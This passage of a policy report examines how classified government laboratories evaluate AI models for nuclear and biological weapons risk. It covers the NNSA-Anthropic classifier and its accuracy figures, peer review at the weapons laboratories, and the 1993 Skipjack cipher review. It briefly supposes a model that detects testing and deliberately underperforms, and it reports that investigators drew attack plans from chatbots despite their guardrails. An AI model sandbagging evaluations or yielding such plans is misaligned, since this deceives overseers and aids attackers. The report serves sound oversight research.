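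After a year of red teaming, NNSA and Anthropic began to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into harmful and harmless. According to Anthropic's August 2025 announcement, NNSA drew up a list of signs that separate a person developing a weapon from one asking about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and wrote it at a classification level that let it share the list with Anthropic. Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier and used example prompts from NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial test prompts. They ran the classifier on these prompts and sent the results to NNSA, which checked the labels. Anthropic then made corrections and repeated the cycle.

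The artificial prompts were useful because NNSA could not share secrets and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. The arrangement also worked because the classifier's task is easier than the red team's. It has to detect that someone is trying to build a weapon, which doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is right. NNSA could therefore help build a public safeguard without releasing any grades.

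### What the classifier's accuracy figures mean

In the test, 96.2% of the classifier's labels were correct. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones, which Anthropic took to suggest that the system would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

The figures support a weaker conclusion. Every error was a missed harmful prompt, so the 3.8% of all prompts that were mislabeled are the same prompts as the 5.2% of harmful prompts that were missed. Dividing 3.8 by 5.2 shows that about 73% of the test prompts were harmful. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the total at more than 300. If the total was about 300, only about 80 prompts were harmless. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7% of harmless prompts would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of those 80.

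Far less than three-quarters of real traffic is harmful. If 100,000 conversations touched on nuclear topics and ten of them came from people who wanted a weapon, the classifier would probably catch nine or ten of those. But if it wrongly flagged even 1% of the rest, it would also raise about 1,000 false alarms, and reviewers would have to go through about 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one.

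The classifier did raise false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged conversations that were only about current events. A second tool, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who did not know it was running. Real use is a fairer test than the artificial prompts, but Anthropic published no error rates from it. Anthropic also did not say whether the 94.8% came from fresh prompts or from ones it had already used to improve the classifier.

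According to the AI Now Institute, its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety, considers the exercise "security theater". She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets. The Nth Country physicists had no access to secrets either, so a model without them might still be able to help. Khlaaf could still be right about Claude 3 Sonnet, which is weak by today's standards. NNSA's red team presumably knows whether she is, but its results are not public. The published accuracy figures measure how well the classifier spots a dangerous conversation, not how dangerous the model's answers would be.

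### Where the work stands in 2026

On February 27, 2026, amid Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. A week later, an NNSA spokesperson said the Energy Department was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem, 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*). As described, the review would cover nuclear safety testing as well as ordinary office use of Claude.

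A California judge temporarily blocked Trump's order in March, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). In August the same judge ruled against the Pentagon on one of its two "supply chain risk" designations, but in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, which lets the Pentagon remove Anthropic's products from its own systems. The appeals court's ruling does not extend to the Energy Department, so it should not prevent NNSA from testing Claude. But no court has required NNSA to do so, and no outcome of the department's review has come to light.

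Anthropic's publications do not show whether the tests continued. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, from the month of the ban, has a section on radiological and nuclear risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September, has sections on chemical and biological risks but no nuclear heading. The September card uses new risk thresholds that cover only chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic may have just reorganized its categories. It may also have lost access to NNSA's testers.

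A dispute over military contracts made it uncertain whether the country's best-known test of AI models on nuclear topics would continue. No university or private evaluator could have taken over the work, because none could have graded the answers.

### Bringing a model to the secrets

A laboratory can ask a model classified questions by copying the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) onto a classified computer. Los Alamos did this with an OpenAI model in 2025, though for research rather than to test the model's dangers.

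The computer was Venado, which Los Alamos inaugurated in April 2024. It has 2,560 of Nvidia's combined processor and graphics chips and was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer in August 2025. Scientists used it for open research in its first year, on subjects such as materials and the power grid. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to work with Microsoft to install o1 or a related model there for scientists from all three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos moved the machine to a classified network that spring, apparently earlier than many had expected, since a laboratory official remarks on the speed of the move in *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). On August 28, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that Venado was running o3.

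A laboratory that has a model's weights on its own classified machine can ask the model secret questions and keep both the questions and the answers inside the laboratory. The developer's staff never receive the transcripts, so they don't need clearances. Testers can also repeat a question thousands of times without revealing the test to the developer.

The drawbacks are also practical. OpenAI had to trust a government laboratory with a copy of one of its most valuable assets. The installation took seven months from the agreement, and OpenAI had released GPT-5 by the time Los Alamos announced the installation. A laboratory that has done this once can probably do it faster the next time, but it would have to be much faster to fit within the 30 days of early access that Trump's order on frontier models allows. A copy on an isolated network also stays unchanged until somebody replaces it, so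 a finding about it may not apply to the version the public is using.

Installing a model is also not the same as evaluating it. When NNSA (2025) announced the installation, it listed uses such as studying how plutonium ages and "ensuring effective guardrails against biological threats". It did not mention testing whether o3 could help someone build a nuclear weapon.

### Biological evaluations

In July 2024 Los Alamos and OpenAI also announced a study of whether GPT-4o could use its ability to see and talk to help people with physical work in a biology laboratory. Most biological tests of AI models at the time used written questions, which don't test the practical skill that often determines whether an experiment works. Experts and novices would carry out a safe procedure and fix what went wrong, with tasks that included growing cells, separating them in a centrifuge and introducing foreign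 genetic material into a host organism. A person making a biological weapon would need some of the same skills.

The design was good, but no results appear to be public. Los Alamos National Laboratory later wrote that its projects with OpenAI had "improved AI safety and assessed reasoning capabilities of the o1 model", but gave no numbers and did not say what had improved. Classification probably does not explain the lack of published results, because a score from a harmless procedure, unlike a nuclear result, could not have revealed a weapons secret. A contract with OpenAI, a lack of time or a disappointing trial could each explain it.

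The laboratories are also much easier to replace in biology than in nuclear weapons work. No statute makes knowledge of pathogens secret from the start, as the Atomic Energy Act does for nuclear weapons, and many qualified biologists work in universities and companies. Anthropic's February system card has about twelve pages on biological evaluations, which include uplift trials, virology tasks and red teaming by CAISI, but less than one page on radiological and nuclear risks.

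Developers can also publish conclusions about biology. In September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It published that judgment with a description of the tests. Neither Anthropic nor NNSA has published anything as specific about nuclear weapons.

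The laboratories could still contribute to biological evaluations that involve classified intelligence, such as what a hostile state's weapons program has tried. Because they have wet laboratories and secure computers on the same site, they could also let a model guide an experiment and compare the outcome with classified reports, which few other evaluators could do.

### Clearances, lost secrets and oversight

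Only people with clearances can draw on this expertise, and clearances often take many months to obtain. A laboratory that wants an outside specialist in AI testing may wait longer for the clearance than a developer takes to produce its next model. It can assign cleared weapons scientists instead, but they may know little about how to prompt a model to show its full capabilities, and an evaluator who does this badly will conclude that the model is safer than it is.

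Secure sites have also had security failures. Gallo recounts that two computer hard drives went missing at Los Alamos in 2000. In 2004 the laboratory mishandled classified data, and a laser accident partly blinded a student. The laboratory closed for seven months at a cost of $370 million, a figure Gallo takes from the trade publication Greenwire. These failures are more than twenty years old, so they are weak evidence of how well Los Alamos guards its networks now. The closure is a more useful warning, because a country that relies on one or two laboratories for nuclear-related AI evaluations loses much of that capacity whenever one shuts.

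The Government Accountability Office has listed the Energy Department's contract management as a high risk for waste and mismanagement since the early 1990s. In 2009 it narrowed the listing to major contracts and projects in two parts of the department, one of them the National Nuclear Security Administration. In 2025 it still wanted better workforce planning and better control of construction costs.

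In 2013, three think tanks that seldom agree, the Center for American Progress, the Heritage Foundation and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argued that the Department of Energy micromanages its laboratories. They pointed to the hundreds of federal employees stationed at the sites and to a growing chain of officials who must approve in advance what research teams and managers should decide for themselves. An AI evaluation would be especially vulnerable to such delays. If each change to a test plan needs approval from Washington, the testers may still be waiting for it when the model goes on sale.

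Since 2002 the department has been moving toward having each laboratory monitor its own performance while officials review the information it collects. The National Academy of Public Administration, a nonprofit that advises the government on management, warned in 2013 that the laboratories' monitoring systems varied in maturity and that the department had to verify that they could catch problems early. Lighter supervision would suit AI testing, where speed matters, but few people outside a laboratory can read its nuclear results, so a weak internal check could leave a mistaken grade uncorrected for years.

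Partnerships with AI companies create newer risks. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that they give attackers more places to break in. The weapons systems stay on closed networks, which are not immune to attack, but the surrounding systems for storing data, training models and working with partners are less protected. Spies who cannot get into Los Alamos may find it easier to steal some of the same data from a company.

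CSIS also warns that if a foreign hacker broke into a shared system only to steal a company's model, American officials might mistake the intrusion for reconnaissance of nuclear systems and retaliate accordingly. The prospect of such retaliation may deter some thieves, but it also makes any misjudgment more serious. CSIS recommends strict identity checks for the planned American Science Cloud, a system for sharing scientific data, and keeping the most sensitive information at the laboratories.

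This critique applies much less to safety testing than to joint science, its main target. A test needs only a copy of the model and a set of questions, which can both stay on a closed network, whereas joint science needs data to move between many institutions. Testing does put unreleased weights and weapons secrets in the same building, which makes the building a better target. But most of the connections that worry CSIS come from the laboratories' other work with AI models.

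### Evaluators who are also customers

The laboratories use AI models as well as test them. According to NNSA, scientists across the national laboratories regularly use OpenAI's models for hundreds of applications. Axios reported in *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026) that when Trump banned Anthropic, Claude was available throughout Livermore, which has nearly 10,000 employees. Anthropic has also joined the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that brings AI into research at all 17 national laboratories.

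The case for these partnerships is partly scientific. Los Alamos and NNSA expect AI to help them analyze diagnostic data, design experiments and solve urgent security problems. Los Alamos director Thom Mason also argues that working with industry keeps the United States ahead. CSIS agrees that models running on the laboratories' machines could help find faults in the nuclear stockpile before they become serious.

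A laboratory can also evaluate a model better if its staff use it regularly. A weapons scientist who has worked with a model for months knows where it makes mistakes and how to phrase a question so that it does well. OpenAI says researchers in its Energy Department partnership test models on problems from their own fields and give structured feedback for future systems. A visiting inspector with a week's access would miss much of what these researchers notice.

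That feedback mostly helps make the product better at science, though, which may also make it more dangerous. The scientists who help a company improve its model's physics are colleagues of the testers who would have to report that its physics abilities had become dangerous, and those scientists may want to keep using the model. Suppose Livermore's testers found that a model gave real help with weapon design. The right response might be to delay or restrict the model, and the laboratory's other scientists could lose a tool they rely on every day. The testers could feel pressure to avoid that outcome even if no developer offered anyone money.

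However, a laboratory that runs a model next to weapons data has strong reasons to want to know the model's faults, because it would suffer directly if the model leaked secrets or gave false results. These reasons apply better to faults that harm the user than to uplift, where the victim would be somebody else and the laboratory's own scientists already know how to design a weapon.

There is no public evidence that any laboratory has softened a finding to protect a product it uses. But outsiders would have trouble detecting this, and they can't easily tell how much a laboratory depends on a given company. Federal agencies publish inventories of how they use AI, but FedScoop notes that these leave out national security uses and most research and development. Those two categories cover most of what a weapons laboratory does. Tri-Valley CAREs, a watchdog group that follows Livermore, argues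 that the laboratory's part in the Genesis Mission deserves close public attention because Livermore combines classified data, experimental facilities and computing power with weapons work.

The Energy Department could reveal more without endangering any secrets. It could list the companies whose models each laboratory uses and the approximate value of each contract, which would give a foreign government little information beyond what is already in the companies' press releases. For each model a laboratory tests, the department could also state whether that laboratory is a customer and whether the testers report to the managers who buy the software.

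## How can restricted evaluations be checked by peers?

When scientists publish a result, scientists who had no part in producing it can look for mistakes, repeat the work, and build careers by showing that the result was wrong. A restricted evaluation reaches far fewer of these outsiders, and those few often work for the same agency as the evaluators.

### What secrecy takes away

In open science, readers find many errors after a paper is published, because referees (the experts who read it beforehand) miss a lot. In a 1998 experiment, editors of the British Medical Journal planted eight weaknesses in a paper and sent it to hundreds of referees. Those who replied found two on average. If each reader independently has a one in four chance of spotting a particular flaw, two readers will both miss it 56% of the time, and a classified report may never have more than two readers. Ten readers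 would all miss it only about 6% of the time.

Secrecy interferes less with repeating an experiment than with other kinds of peer checking. In 2015 a large group of psychologists reported repeating 100 published studies. Although 97% of the original studies had reported a statistically significant effect, only 36% of the repeats found one. A second cleared team can repeat a secret experiment in the same way if somebody pays for it and gives the team the same access as the first.

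The reward for criticism is the hardest part of peer review to keep when results are restricted. A university researcher can turn a refutation of a well-known paper into a publication and perhaps a job, but a cleared evaluator who refutes a colleague has only a memo that future employers can't read, and must keep working with that colleague. Few people will volunteer to do this, so an agency that wants criticism usually has to assign someone to it.

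### How the weapons laboratories review each other

Until the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, a test could show a designer at Los Alamos or Livermore that a calculation was wrong. Afterwards, both laboratories depended on computer simulations, and they and Sandia relied much more on peer review. In the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015), a committee of cleared experts assessed how well that peer review worked.

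It found that each laboratory took part each year in about 800 reviews of weapons or weapons science. About half were internal, and the rest included people from the other two laboratories or from outside the weapons complex, such as military customers, academics and Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment.

The most demanding reviews feed into the annual assessment, in which each laboratory's director reports on the safety and reliability of the warheads they are responsible for and on whether any problem requires an underground test. Since about 2008, the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore have each had a team at the other laboratory assess their warheads, under the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process (INWAP). The reviewers build their own model of the weapon and run their own computer codes. The two laboratories also use different models of how plutonium behaves, so agreement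 between their results is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of the same program.

Each laboratory must also have a red team, with members from both of the other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2007) reports that red team members could interview staff without telling management first. Some members were retired, which the laboratories thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budget of their own and could not run experiments or gather data.

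The U.S. Code allows a stronger check, in which a "dual validation team" does its own calculations and experiments. The nearest precedent is a 1996 and 1997 review of the W76 submarine warhead. Two separate teams, one from each design laboratory with its Sandia partners, examined the weapon's design and test history in depth. The laboratories then moved to smaller reviews, which they found less cumbersome.

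| Review | Reviewers | What they can use | Who receives the findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| INWAP | A team at the other design laboratory | Their own models and codes | The director who asked for the review |
| Red team | Experts from all three laboratories, some retired | Interviews and the laboratory's own technical reports | The laboratory's director |
| Dual validation team (optional) | Experts from the design laboratory not responsible for the warhead | All underground test and inspection data, plus their own calculations and experiments | The responsible laboratory |
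| Strategic Command's advisers | Mostly retired laboratory and military staff | Briefings at a week-long annual conference | The commander responsible for using the weapons |

The law also lets dissenting views reach the President and Congress. A laboratory director's report must summarize and discuss the red team's findings. The Energy and Defense Secretaries must send the report to the President "without change", though they may add comments, and the President must forward it to Congress by March 15. If the President misses that deadline, the laboratory directors and the head of Strategic Command must brief the congressional defense committees. A separate provision of the U.S. Code, *Advice to President and Congress regarding safety, security, and reliability*, forbids anyone, including the President's representatives, to stop a director from giving Congress professional views on the stockpile.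 Strategic Command's advisers write their own report, in which they note where they disagree with the laboratories.

The summary is the weakest part of the arrangement because the director of the criticized laboratory writes it. The statute provides no separate channel for a red team member who thinks the director has softened an objection. Even so, the arrangement is much better than anything in Executive Order 14409, which does not require officials to record a disagreement about an AI model or pass it on to anyone.

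### What the committee found

The National Academies called the laboratories' peer review generally "healthy and robust." The best evidence is a set of errors and disagreements that reviewers resolved. In one case, Sandia's staff and in-house reviews had missed a mathematical error in the safety design of a system that arms and fires a warhead. A reviewer from the British weapons establishment, who had not worked on weapons systems, found it, and the Air Force made changes to reduce the problem.

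In another case, Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the aging of plutonium mattered. Someone who knew about nuclear fuel but had no weapons experience suggested a better way to study the question, and both laboratories adopted it. These examples support the committee's main criticism that reviewers who are all insiders can be too close to a program to see its weaknesses. The committee wanted Sandia to follow its own written guidance and use more outsiders. Los Alamos and Livermore lacked written rules for most reviews, including who should take part and what to do with the findings.

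Reviews did not always lead to fixes. The Air Force or Navy sometimes did not act on a reviewer's recommendation, perhaps because of cost. In one case, a production team did not fully address a problem, though a more rigorous review might have persuaded it to.

The committee also thought that much of the benefit came before the review began. Designers who know an expert will question them recalculate everything, and they are more likely than the reviewer to notice their own mistakes. If this is right, counting the errors that reviewers find underestimates the value of review. AI evaluators might also prepare their transcripts and grading notes more carefully if they knew a second team would read them.

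The review of competing designs for the Reliable Replacement Warhead went badly because of its setting. The Los Alamos and Livermore teams criticized each other's designs in a large meeting that included Defense Department and NNSA officials. Both designs improved, but the laboratories had no chance to argue out the technical points between themselves first, and the resentment lasted until at least 2015. INWAP works better partly because its findings go only to a director, who doesn't use them to make funding decisions. However, a director can more easily ignore criticism that nobody else has heard. A sensible compromise is to let the two teams argue in private for a fixed time and then require both to put any remaining disagreement in writing.

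The committee looked for cases in which peer review had failed to find a problem and found no clear example. This is weak evidence that peer review works, because without explosive tests, a flaw that every reviewer missed could go unnoticed in a warhead for decades. The committee also relied on the laboratories to choose suitable speakers, although it sent questions in advance, and NNSA sponsored the study. AI evaluators can more easily learn how often review fails, because thousands of users discover what a model can do once it is released. An agency could check each review against what users had found six months after the model's release.

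### Cleared outside panels

An agency can also bring in cleared experts from outside its community for a particular study, as the government did for the 1993 review of the Skipjack cipher. The best-known standing group of this kind is JASON, whose members are mostly academic scientists and engineers. JASON had advised the Pentagon and other agencies for about sixty years when the Pentagon tried to drop it in 2019.

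The National Academies committee does not count JASON members as peers in the strict sense, because many could not do the work they review. A physicist with no experience of AI could still notice that a test has too few tasks to support its conclusion, or that its graders knew which answer they were supposed to prefer, but would probably not notice that the evaluators had prompted the model badly.

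JASON's independence comes largely from choosing its own members, who serve for a very long time. In 2002 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, which then oversaw the group, tried to choose new members, and JASON refused. According to Physics World, the dispute ended when the nonprofit MITRE took over managing JASON and answered directly to the Pentagon's research under secretary.

That office later ended the arrangement. Defense News' *Pentagon confirms it is ending the Jason advisory contract* (2019) reported that the department might still ask JASON for advice. But other agencies also hired the group through that contract, so losing it threatened all of the group's work, WUWF explained. The Pentagon said it now needed only one study. Steven Aftergood, who followed government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, thought officials had tired of paying for blunt advice.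 Nobody has published evidence showing which explanation is right.

NNSA stepped in and gave JASON an eight-month contract. According to the Exchange Monitor, the contract covered studies of cybersecurity, the detection of high-altitude nuclear explosions, and plutonium aging. In December 2019 Congress ordered the Pentagon to make a new arrangement with JASON. The Federation of American Scientists' *JASON Abides* (2020) recounts that the Pentagon then requested no money for it in the 2021 budget, and the House added $3 million. JASON survived because it had a second customer and supporters in Congress. A new panel of AI reviewers would have neither, so it should start with contracts from at least two agencies.

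JASON would be more useful for checking a benchmark than for checking tests of each new model. In the summer of 2023, it studied research security for the National Science Foundation, which released the report the following March. Most JASON reports are classified or otherwise restricted, so its members' criticism usually reaches only the agency that paid for the study and whoever that agency chooses to tell.

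### Classified journals and conferences

Journals and conferences for people with security clearances can restore some of the reward for criticism. The NSA started an internal technical journal in 1956 and has since declassified many of its articles. The weapons laboratories hold classified conferences on weapons physics and computer codes. In the 2010s the Office of the Director of National Intelligence backed the *Journal of Sensitive Cyber Research and Engineering*, a peer-reviewed journal for work that researchers could not publish openly.

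These outlets give cleared scientists evidence of good work that they can show, at least to employers with clearances. They also reach readers who weren't chosen as reviewers, which a commissioned panel can't do. But the readership is small. Publication also takes months, so a journal could not catch an error before a model's release.

For AI testing, such a journal would be most useful for sharing methods and failures. An evaluator who found that a certain style of prompt revealed a hidden ability could tell every other cleared team, and one who lost a month to a faulty test could save others from repeating the mistake. But teams that read the same articles and adopt the same techniques become more alike, which makes a second team less useful.

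### Repeating a test blind

In a blind repetition, the second team does not know what the first team found. This matters because people tend to stop looking for errors once they get the answer they expect. If the second team knows that the first found a model harmless, it may stop after its first failed attempt to get a dangerous answer, when it would otherwise have tried again.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the treaty banning those weapons, has for years checked sample results without giving outsiders access to the samples. When inspectors collect a sample, the organization sends portions to at least two approved laboratories, along with control samples whose contents it already knows. The laboratories do not know which samples are the controls. They must also pass regular proficiency tests, and a laboratory fails if it reports a chemical that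 isn't there. The organization can therefore trust a result when two laboratories agree on it.

AI evaluators could copy most of this. A coordinator who belongs to neither team would give both teams the same question, such as whether a model can help a beginner open the toy safe. Each team would submit its method and result before seeing the other's. The coordinator could also mix in answers from a much weaker model or from a locksmith, without telling the graders which were which. If the graders scored the weak model's answers almost as highly as the locksmith's, the coordinator would know the grading was unreliable before anyone relied on the result.

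When the teams disagree, they should exchange transcripts and find out why. Los Alamos and Livermore do this when their simulations give different results, and the National Academies committee found that working through the differences improved both laboratories' understanding of the weapon.

### Checking a finding that a model is safe

The most worrying error in a dangerous-capability test is wrongly finding a model safe. A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the evaluators did not draw the ability out. Drawing it out, which evaluators call elicitation, includes writing good prompts and giving the model suitable tools, enough time and several attempts.

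Suppose one team gives a model each toy-safe task once and records 31 correct answers out of 50. Another team lets the same model take notes, enlarge the photographs and check its own work, and records 44. Both counts are correct, but only the second comes close to measuring what a determined thief could get from the model. Reviewers who read only the first team's report would probably find nothing wrong with it.

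How much a check can catch therefore depends on how much of the work the second team redoes:

| Check | What the second team needs | What it can catch | What it will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the report | The report | Conclusions that go beyond the evidence | Wrong grades |
| Grade the transcripts again | Transcripts and answer key | Wrong or inconsistent grades | Poor elicitation |
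| Run the same test again | The model, tasks and software | Lucky or unlucky results | Flaws in the tasks or the setup |
| Build a new test | The model and the question | Poor elicitation and flawed tasks | Blind spots that both teams share |

A rerun on the same simulated network would have reproduced the setup error in Britain's Zero Energy test. To catch poor elicitation, a second team has to write its own prompts and build its own tools, much as INWAP reviewers use their own codes. A second team can also find weaknesses in products already on sale. *Major AI platforms generated viable plans for terrorist attacks, GAO finds* (Dille, 2026) reported that federal investigators had used four leading chatbots to develop detailed attack plans despite the chatbots' guardrails.

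A finding of danger is easier to check than a finding of safety. If a model opens the toy safe even once, a locksmith can read the transcript and confirm that the method works. The second team need not reproduce the success, because its own failure might just reflect worse prompts. If neither team gets the model to open the safe, no transcript can prove that a third team would fail as well. (Uplift trials are different, because they compare groups of people, and a small trial can show a benefit by chance.)

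An agency short of money should therefore spend it on second teams for models that the first team found safe. But if second teams check only those models, they will know what the first team found. The agency can avoid this by starting both teams at once, or by also sending the second team some models that the first team found dangerous.

### How much a second team helps

A simple calculation shows why the second team must be different from the first. The numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a team testing models with a dangerous ability fails to find it 30% of the time. If a second team is just as good and its misses have nothing to do with the first team's, both teams miss the ability in 9% of cases:

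0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09

Now suppose that 20 of those 30 percentage points come from a blind spot that both teams share. Perhaps the developer lent them the same version of the model with some of its refusals still in place, and both teams mistook the refusals for ignorance. In these 20% of cases, both teams always miss the ability. In the other 80%, each team misses it for reasons of its own. Those misses make up the remaining 10 points, so each team's chance of a miss in these cases is 0.10 ÷ 0.80, or 12.5%. The chance that both miss it overall is therefore:

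0.20 + (0.80 × 0.125²) = 0.2125

The second team has cut the rate of missed abilities from 30% to about 21%, though the agency may have expected 9%. A third team with the same blind spot would reduce it only to about 20%. A weaker second team that misses the ability 40% of the time, but whose misses are unrelated to the first team's, would cut the rate to 12% (0.30 × 0.40). An agency should therefore often choose a slightly worse second team that works differently from the first over an excellent one that works the same way.

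Nobody knows how large the shared blind spot is, but agencies can look for likely causes. Teams share weaknesses when they use the same testing software, hire from the same few places or depend on the same advice from the developer about how to prompt its model. CAISI ran one of its cyber tests with Inspect, the British institute's software. This saved work, but a bug in Inspect could mislead both institutes. The National Academies reported a similar worry about Los Alamos and Livermore, where staff increasingly moved between the laboratories and officials encouraged them to share codes.

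Both teams may share some blind spots, whichever teams are chosen. If a model detects that it is being tested and deliberately does badly, both teams may underestimate its abilities, however different their prompts are. To detect this, they would need other methods, such as training the model further on the dangerous task to see whether the ability suddenly appears.

### Fitting a check into 30 days

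The weapons laboratories can review work slowly because warheads stay in service for decades. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Foundation of stockpile confidence* reports that the work behind the director's annual letter takes nearly 14 months and involves more than 1,000 staff. Executive Order 14409 gives the testers of a new AI model at most 30 days.

Two teams can work within that limit if they start together. AISI ran its Zero Energy test of GPT-6.2 Astra in four days. If two teams tested a model in parallel for twelve days, exchanged transcripts, and spent another week resolving their differences, the developer would still have about eleven days to fix what they found. If the second team waited for the first to finish and write its report, the developer might have no time left.

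Computing would add little to the cost of a second team, since AISI's twelve runs of GPT-6.2 Astra cost roughly $2,000 in all. Most of the expense would be staff. The second team has to build its tasks and tools before the model arrives, and cleared specialists who are checking one model cannot test another at the same time. An office as small as the Commerce Department's testing center could end up testing half as many models if it assigned a second team to each one.

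Repeating an evaluation in full also burdens the developer, whose staff must answer questions from two teams and set up two copies of a model with reduced safeguards, either of which could be stolen. Google might reasonably agree to this for a cyber test that could delay a launch, but refuse it for a routine test of a minor update. Agencies could reserve full repetition for models that are clearly more capable than their predecessors. For other models, they could have a second person regrade a sample of transcripts.

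Some checking can wait until after the release. Reviewers can regrade the transcripts months later if the agreement with the developer lets the government keep them. Rerunning the test is harder once the loan of the test version ends, because the public version has its safeguards on and may differ in other ways. The agreement should therefore let reviewers use the original test version again for a few months. They would be too late to stop a bad release, but they could still correct the test before the next model arrives.

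### Can a small cleared community stay independent-minded?

People with the right clearances and skills often know each other, and a reviewer may need a favorable review from the same colleague next year. The National Academies committee still found a strong culture of questioning at the weapons laboratories, which suggests that honest criticism is possible in secret work. But Los Alamos and Livermore had advantages that AI evaluators lack. They had been rivals since the 1950s, each had hundreds of experts, and both could check their codes against test data.

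James Doyle's case is less encouraging. Doyle had worked at Los Alamos for 17 years when he published a 2013 article arguing for eliminating nuclear weapons. Gronlund (2014), in *Los Alamos, Freedom of Speech, and Nuclear Disaster*, notes that the article carried the required statement that the views were his own. Laboratory officials later declared that it contained classified information, and in 2014 Doyle lost his job in what Los Alamos called a layoff. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard, told the Center for Public Integrity (2014) that nothing in the article could damage national security. Doyle would not name the article in an interview because he feared breaking his nondisclosure agreement.

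Doyle criticized national policy, not a colleague's calculation, so his case is weak evidence of how laboratories treat technical disagreement. But a critic with a security clearance takes a risk that an academic critic doesn't, because the employer can restrict the criticism itself. An evaluator who thinks an agency has wrongly called a model safe may be aware of that risk even if nobody makes a threat.

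Secrecy also reduces the number of possible critics. *Safeguarding the Research Enterprise* (Kemp, Prince and colleagues, 2024), a set of slides on JASON's 2023 study, warns that formal controls on research discourage some people and organizations from taking part and hinder rigorous work. The weapons laboratories have partly offset this by working for other agencies, which brought them $1.656 billion in research funding in fiscal 2013. The National Academies committee expected this work to widen the pool of qualified reviewers, because it employs cleared scientists outside the weapons program. AI evaluators could similarly borrow cleared statisticians or software testers from agencies that don't work on AI.

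Each review panel should include at least one outsider, because outsiders made the two most striking contributions in the National Academies' examples. Retired staff can also help because they no longer need a promotion, but they may have spent their careers building the methods under review.

Agencies can also get help from people without clearance. An agency could publish a harmless version of a secret test, with the same software, scoring rules and number of attempts, but with toy safes in place of weapons. An uncleared graduate student who found a scoring error in the toy-safe version would probably have found it in the secret one too.

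## Why should outsiders believe a finding they cannot read?

Reviewers with clearances can assure an agency that its evaluation is sound, but a hospital manager, a foreign government or a rival developer who cannot read it has only the reviewers' word. Governments have asked for this kind of trust before. In three disputes about encryption and one about bird flu, enough information later became public to check what officials and their advisers had said.

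### The Skipjack cipher

In April 1993 the Clinton administration announced Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones and computers. It would keep eavesdroppers out, but the government would hold a copy of each chip's key so police with a court order could listen in. The NSA had designed the chip's cipher, Skipjack, and classified it Secret. Critics worried about a trapdoor, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could use. The President therefore offered outside experts access to the cipher so that they could publish their conclusions.

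NIST invited 11 experts to review the Skipjack cipher, and five accepted. They needed clearances and could not reveal how the cipher worked. About five weeks after their first meeting, they announced their findings in *SKIPJACK Review Interim Report* (Brickell, Denning and colleagues, 1993). They found no significant risk that anyone would break Skipjack by a shortcut, or that anyone would break it by trying every key within the next 30 to 40 years.

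Readers could check the claim about trying every key. Skipjack's 80-bit keys were 24 bits longer than those of the existing standard cipher, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys. If the cost of computing halves every 18 months, it takes 24 × 1.5 = 36 years for breaking Skipjack to become as cheap as breaking the older cipher was in 1993.

Readers had to take the claim about shortcuts on trust, and the five reviewers were open about what it was based on. They did not have time for an evaluation on the NSA's scale, which would have taken many years of work. Instead, they mostly reviewed how the NSA had designed and tested the cipher, then ran some tests of their own on an NSA computer with help from NSA staff. They also listed their employers, and one of them worked for AT&T, which was building a telephone device around the chip.

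The government declassified Skipjack on June 24, 1998. Biham, Biryukov and colleagues posted their first analysis the next day in *Observations on the SkipJack Encryption Algorithm* (1998). By July 2 they could break a version that omitted three of Skipjack's 320 XOR operations (simple steps that combine two strings of bits). The attack took a few seconds on a personal computer.

The full cipher, which scrambles each message in 32 rounds, did better. *Cryptanalysis of Skipjack Reduced to 31 Rounds Using Impossible Differentials* (Biham, Biryukov and Shamir, 2005) describes an attack on 31 of those rounds. The attack takes about a quarter as many steps as trying every key, but the attacker must first get the victim to encrypt at least 17 billion chosen messages. It does not extend directly to all 32 rounds, and no practical attack on the full cipher is publicly known.

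The five reviewers were therefore right about the cipher the government used, but they did not tell the public how narrow its security margin might be. An agency that reports only that an AI model fell below a danger threshold also leaves out the margin. More time might not have helped the reviewers, because the 31-round attack used a new variant of a known technique, and cryptographers developed that variant after they could study the cipher openly. One correct review is also weak evidence of how often secret reviews are correct, particularly since governments may be more willing to declassify work that makes them look good.

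The review also covered only Skipjack, and the five experts put off judging the rest of the Clipper system until a later report. *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (Blaze, 2011) describes how, in 1994, a researcher without access to the classified details found a flaw in the mechanism meant to guarantee the government's access. The NSA had lent him a device to experiment with and agreed that he could publish. Anyone who took the experts' approval of Skipjack as approval of the whole system would have been wrong within a year.

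### The Data Encryption Standard

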